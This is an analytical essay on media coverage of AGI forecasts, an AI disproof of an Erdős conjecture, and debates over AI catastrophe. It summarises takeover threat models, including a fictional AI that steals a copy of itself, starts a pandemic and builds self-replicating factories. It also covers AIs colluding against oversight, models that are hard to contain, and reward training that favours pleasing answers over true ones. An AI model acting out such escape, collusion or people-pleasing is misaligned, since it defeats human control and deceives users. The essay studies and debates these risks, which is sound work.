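In September 2025 Altman told Die Welt that AI might plausibly make discoveries beyond unaided humans, his lower standard for superintelligence, in "another couple of years", or around 2027. In the anniversary post that Schreiner covered that December, he predicted superintelligence within ten years, by 2035. This is about the same outer limit as his "few thousand days", which Schreiner did not point out. By early 2026 Altman no longer gave numbers. He said AGI was "pretty close", superintelligence was "not that far off", and the takeoff would be faster than he had thought,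 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

OpenAI also changed how it described the arrival of AGI. In early 2025 Bastian reported in The Decoder that the company no longer expected AI to become superhuman in one dramatic moment, and now expected steady improvement. The company called its 2019 decision to withhold the language model GPT-2 "outsized caution" that came from the old view. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. He said that the staged release of GPT-2 was already gradual, and reasonable given what people knew then.

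Bastian's summary that OpenAI "has abandoned" the single moment makes the change sound more abrupt than it was. TIME quotes a company post from 2023 that called the first AGI "just a point along a continuum of intelligence". Gradual progress can still be fast, so Altman can consistently expect both a continuum and a fast takeoff. But a continuum makes his forecasts harder to test, because no particular day has to look different from the one before. OpenAI presented this as a good thing in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which describes how the Turing test "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on.

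### Context and commercial interests

The Decoder's early-2025 report on Hassabis has the most context of any in the series. It includes a median forecast of 2030 for AGI from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and a recent survey in which most AI researchers didn't believe language models could achieve AGI. The Metaculus figure is useful, although the report doesn't say what the forecasters counted as AGI. The survey is compatible with Hassabis's view, since it concerned the method and he also thinks that today's models are missing something. A survey about dates, such as one cited by TIME, would have been a better check. In that survey, more than 2,700 researchers gave a 10 percent chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027.

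The report also quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who dismissed AGI predictions as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nadella had a financial reason to play AGI down. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and, under their agreement at the time, would lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived. The agreement reportedly set the threshold at a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits and left the final decision to the reasonable discretion of OpenAI's board. Altman had a reason to talk AGI up, because OpenAI was losing billions a year and needed investors to believe in what came next.

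Bastian did discuss money in his report on OpenAI's change of view. He described the $100 billion clause and remarked that learning from released products, which OpenAI now presented as its approach to safety, "aligns well with their commercial strategy". The reports on Hassabis contain no comparable remarks, although he runs the AI laboratory of a company that sells AI. LeCun also has a financial interest, because he left Meta to found AMI, a start-up built around world models, and gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end. Schreiner mentioned the new company near the end of his debate report, whereas the December 2025 report described LeCun only as "Meta's outgoing AI researcher". These interests don't make anyone's forecast wrong, but readers should know that all four men were talking about the value of their own businesses.

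### The forecasts and the mathematics of 2026

In the same month as the "foothills" speech, AI produced a result that bears on several of these claims. Suppose you place n points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a grid in which that count grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Doubling the points therefore multiplies the number of pairs by 2^1.014, about one percent more than double, whereas Erdős had expected the extra gain to shrink towards zero.

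The model reached its result using algebraic number theory, a field that few people had thought relevant. Erdős's grid comes from a number system called the Gaussian integers. To extend it, the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at every step. Sawin explained that the more obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of a single richer system, only gives the old bound again. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains this clearly and quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics "without any hesitation".

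Vinyals's remark that models couldn't yet produce real breakthroughs was therefore out of date almost as soon as he made it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports ten further advances from OpenAI's Astra model on 1 August, and mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

Hassabis's list of missing abilities holds up better. A long proof requires a kind of planning, but in a setting with fixed rules and no surprises, much like Go. Solving a problem doesn't show that a model will remember what it learned and build on it next month, or that it performs consistently. A DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, which is remarkable, but Hassabis's complaint was that such systems still fail on easy questions, and success on hard ones can't refute that.

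The result is more awkward for LeCun. That same May he argued that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, and he cited a line in the spirit of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Nobody knew how to beat Erdős's grid, and a general-purpose model that OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for mathematics found a way. LeCun could reply that the model had already learned a huge amount of number theory, but so has any human who could have found the proof. The disproof supports Brown's side of their debate on reasoning. It doesn't affect LeCun's argument about the physical world or show whether the same methods will produce a robot that can load a dishwasher, since the physical world doesn't come in discrete symbols as mathematics does.

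Altman's forecast to Die Welt looks good on a generous reading. He had allowed a couple of years for discoveries that humans "cannot make on their own", and this one took eight months. It is less clear that humans couldn't have made it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, thought a person could have found the construction, but only if they had spent serious time on the problem, assumed Erdős was wrong, wanted to extend his grid to other number systems and knew a specialised branch of number theory; nobody had met all four conditions in eighty years.

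## Warnings of catastrophe and the critics of doom

Three years before the Erdős result, rapid progress had already alarmed Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT. In April 2023 he quit his job at Google so that he could criticise AI development freely. Bastian reported his departure in The Decoder (2023) on 1 May, using an interview Hinton gave to the New York Times. Bastian also wrote the site's short item on Yoshua Bengio's warnings. The site's reports on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide shutdown of AI, and on two critics of "doomsayers" name no author, so neither can be credited to Schreiner.

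### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind after studying Google's and OpenAI's language models, which he considered worse than the brain in some ways and far better in others. According to a subheading in Bastian's report, Hinton believes he "miscalculated" by 30 to 50 years. Taken literally, that would mean such machines had already arrived, but Hinton gave no new date.

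Most of the dangers he named don't require a superhuman machine. He feared that fake text, photos and videos would leave people unable to tell what was true, that AI would take over more than tedious work, and that armies would build autonomous weapons. He also thought companies shouldn't scale up their systems until they knew whether they could control them. He said that Google had been careful until about a year earlier, but that Microsoft had since started a race that might be unstoppable without global regulation.

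Bastian added the bleakest argument in an update on 4 May. Hinton had told The Guardian that he knew of no examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". This is weak evidence, because people have never built anything more intelligent than themselves, so there have been few chances for an example to arise. But nobody has yet shown that such control is possible.

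Bastian ends by saying there is little controversy that AI systems can greatly affect our lives, whether they are generally intelligent or "merely cognitively powerful". That is right about propaganda, jobs and weapons, since a program can write convincing lies without being able to do anything else. Those worries therefore don't depend on the dispute over AGI, where Bastian cites LeCun and Marcus for the view that deep learning needs fundamentally different architectures. But Bastian's point doesn't cover the loss of control, which Hinton feared because the machines would be more intelligent than us.

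### Bengio and LawZero

Bastian's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, published by The Decoder, is one paragraph and a quotation. It draws on an October 2023 interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio*. Bengio feared that AI would outpace regulation and threaten democracy and national security, and that a few companies would gain economic dominance and perhaps political control. He wanted an organisation to defend humanity, but Bastian doesn't explain what it would do.

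In the quotation, Bengio says that regulation can make catastrophes less likely or, "equivalently", delay them. The two are equivalent if the risk is the same every year. With a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, the average wait is 50 years, and halving the risk doubles the wait to 100. A pause only delays the danger unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

Bastian quoted nobody who disagreed, although the Bulletin interview covered why leading researchers differ over the risks. Bengio and LeCun were also arguing on Facebook about extinction that month, as The Peak reported in *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*.

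Bengio moved from warnings to engineering in June 2025, when he launched LawZero, a non-profit safety laboratory, with $30 million from donors including Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. He explained its main project, "Scientist AI", in a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours (2026) summarised in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

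Developers train today's models to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio thinks imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards teach a model to give pleasing answers rather than true ones. He would instead train a model to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. The training data would separate established facts, such as proofs and measurements, from records of what people have said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the model would have to explain why they wrote it, and the best explanation is that they are wrong.

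The result should be a predictor with no goals, like a weather model. It could first serve as a monitor, estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm so that the developers' software could block dangerous actions. Bengio hopes to later turn it into an agent by asking it which actions would safely achieve a user's goal. The Next Web described LawZero's approach as removing agency entirely, so turning the predictor into an agent would be a significant extension.

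Bengio said he had mathematical guarantees for the design, but he had not yet published them when he recorded the interview in April 2026. The guarantees would apply only to models that meet his training conditions, and LawZero would lose them if it took the cheaper route of adapting existing models. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale version would cost billions, and critics doubt that it would arrive in time to matter.

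He had also come to think that a small group using AI to build a lasting dictatorship was probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he saw a way to prevent the accident. That same May, The Next Web ran a headline about extinction within a decade, but the interview behind it dated from the previous autumn, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) had covered it for Fortune in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Bastian's 2023 item, though thin, had at least mentioned the concentration of power.

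### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Bengio considers even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying unacceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. Albergotti (2025) interviewed Yudkowsky for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* on 12 September, the week before his and Soares's book was due out. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* is undated but calls the book new, so it probably appeared around then.

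The Decoder describes Yudkowsky's position as resting on "a simple assumption" that superintelligence built with current methods would end humanity. That is actually the book's conclusion. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, sets out how the authors reach it:

1. Someone will eventually build superintelligence. Companies are trying to and would profit from it, AI could speed up the research, and no law of physics forbids it.
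2. Engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers and tell how it will behave.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings, but it defends its pieces and lays traps as though it wanted to win.
4. The goals won't be the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream and Doritos.
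5. A superintelligence with strange goals would see little use in keeping people around.
6. It would win any conflict, because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that nobody can anticipate.

The conclusion needs all six steps. If they were independent and each were 90 percent likely, the chance of all six holding would be only 53 percent. That is far from certain, but it would still be an excellent reason not to build the AI. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which defends the book, argues that the optimists also need a series of claims to be true, and that it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure of them all. The response was that the book doesn't argue for a "10% chance of ruin". This is fair criticism of the book's confidence, but much weaker evidence that going ahead would be safe.

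### A treaty without a timeline

Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down. Article I of the authors' draft treaty would bar countries from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advanced towards it. It would also require them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty.

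MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives limits in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Governments would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model. The Future of Life Institute had suggested a limit on computation as a test for its 2023 pause, and MIRI's figures are an example of what such a limit might be.

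According to The Decoder, Yudkowsky considers everything short of prohibition "meaningless", including research on how models work inside. Kraus reports a milder view, in which Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help with such research but say that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it.

Yudkowsky also refuses to tie policy to forecasts. "What is this obsession with timelines?" he asked. He argues that it would be reckless to delay on the grounds that a breakthrough might be ten, twenty or fifty years away. The best reason for this, given on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, so nobody can safely wait until AI gets close to them. But dates still matter, because a ban that began fifty years early would have to hold for fifty years, and the authors concede that a monitoring regime can't last forever.

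### Three unsettled questions

Kraus doubts that the authors have shown how hard alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, is. They compare it to building space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, and to nuclear reactors and cybersecurity. Kraus replies that analogies can mislead, and that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He also thinks AI might help solve the problem.

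Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to do so would already be too dangerous to trust. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* adds that people couldn't tell the AI's correct solutions from its mistakes or traps. If developers keep rejecting plans with visible flaws, they may end up with one whose flaws are too complicated to see. This is a strong objection to accepting one grand solution from an AI, but a weaker one to accepting small results that people can test for themselves. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as in mathematics. But a proof checker needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for a safe superintelligence.

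Their supplement also gives an example of developers failing to get what they wanted. Elon Musk wanted a "truth-seeking" AI, and his company instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows how poorly developers can steer a model's behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that a model has lasting goals of its own.

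Even a misaligned superintelligence might fail to take over. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic self-replicating factories. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could make each step harder, and that people could use cheap AI models to watch for scheming. Other AI systems might also resist. The book's website has a reply to this, which is that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude. Kraus thinks that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion, so this dispute depends partly on how hard alignment is.

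He also finds the world around Sable implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. The mathematical part of the story has now happened. Mills (2026) recounted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the hypothesis. Both companies have been more careful than Sable's makers. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. This supports Kraus's view of how people would behave, although Mills's sources also said the strongest models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

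Kraus hopes that developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI weak enough to test safely is too different from the first one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked on the weaker AI may fail on the dangerous one. Kraus says they don't explain why they expect such a sharp difference. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Collier on IABIED* likewise thought that, without a sudden jump, the case was perhaps plausible but not certain.

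*Will there be warning shots?* argues that we shouldn't count on a smaller disaster to save us, because the shock would help only if people had already begun to prepare. This is a good argument for preparing now, which governments could do without first agreeing that doom is almost certain.

### The charge that warnings cause despair

LeCun had already compared existential fears to an "apocalyptic cult" in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He repeated the charge in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. The report is undated but probably predates late 2024, since it describes the other researcher, François Chollet, as still at Google. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, many of the people the two researchers criticize prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety.

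LeCun said pessimists "just get depressed and give up". Chollet said he sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 or 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Others had stopped because they expected AGI to bring an age of abundance. He called both groups eschatological (end-of-the-world) cults.

The evidence came from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. A Twitter user had shared messages in which members described "months of grief", anxiety, and trouble sleeping and eating. There is no reason to doubt their distress, but the user picked the messages to show the effects of what he called a "malicious ideology", and people who join such a group are already worried. A few messages therefore can't show how common the distress is or what caused it. The messages also fit LeCun's description poorly, since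 people who have joined a campaign haven't given up.

Even good evidence that the warnings cause harm wouldn't show that they were false. A correct diagnosis of a fatal disease may leave the patient depressed, but it is still correct. LeCun himself said that people shouldn't dismiss a risk just because it causes fear. Harm is a good reason to deliver warnings carefully and to avoid claiming more certainty than the evidence allows. Chollet's example is about certainty, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent will still probably need a pension.

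By May 2026 LeCun was telling people "Don't listen to CEOs," because they profit when people think their products are powerful, as quoted in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He added that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. Axios reported that he had called extinction fears "extremely destructive". A day later, Angelo's Fortune headline applied the phrase to chief executives who hype job losses, in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (2026). Angelo noted that no research was available on how the job warnings affect high-school students.

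Critics of the extinction statement had pointed to the same commercial motive, but it can't explain Yudkowsky's warnings, since he wants the companies shut down. According to Mills, by November 2026 many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, a concern that is hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

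Not all of LeCun's reassurances have held up. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in their online supplement as saying in 2023 that hard-to-steer systems like today's language models were "not the type of system that we are going to give agency to", but companies now sell such systems as agents.

### Who got to answer

| Subject | Author and date | Where the quotations come from | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
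| Hinton | Bastian, May 2023 | The New York Times, The Guardian | LeCun and Marcus on the route to AGI, nobody on the dangers |
| Bengio | Bastian, about October 2023 | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Unknown, about September 2025 | The New York Times, the book | None |
| LeCun and Chollet | Unknown, probably before late 2024 | Social media posts, PauseAI's chat group | None |

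The Hinton report also has the most useful context, because Bastian explains what changed Hinton's mind and where other researchers disagree. The report on Yudkowsky and Soares mentions Yudkowsky's support for military strikes on rogue data centres and calls him controversial, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with his argument. The report on LeCun and Chollet includes no reply from anyone accused of belonging to a cult. The closest it comes is a group member's remark that experts are often wrong, which can be used against either side.

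The reports cover both camps, but the camps mostly don't answer each other's arguments. LeCun and Chollet criticise the effects of the warnings and hardly address the reasoning behind them. Bastian's later report in The Decoder on LeCun's attack on Amodei comes closer to addressing that reasoning, because it summarises LeCun's technical case that language models can't reason or plan well. But it is also one-sided, since it includes LeCun's suggestion that Amodei may have a "huge superiority complex" and no reply from Amodei. LeCun's technical case doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book either, because they are worried about future systems that could reason and plan far better than any human.
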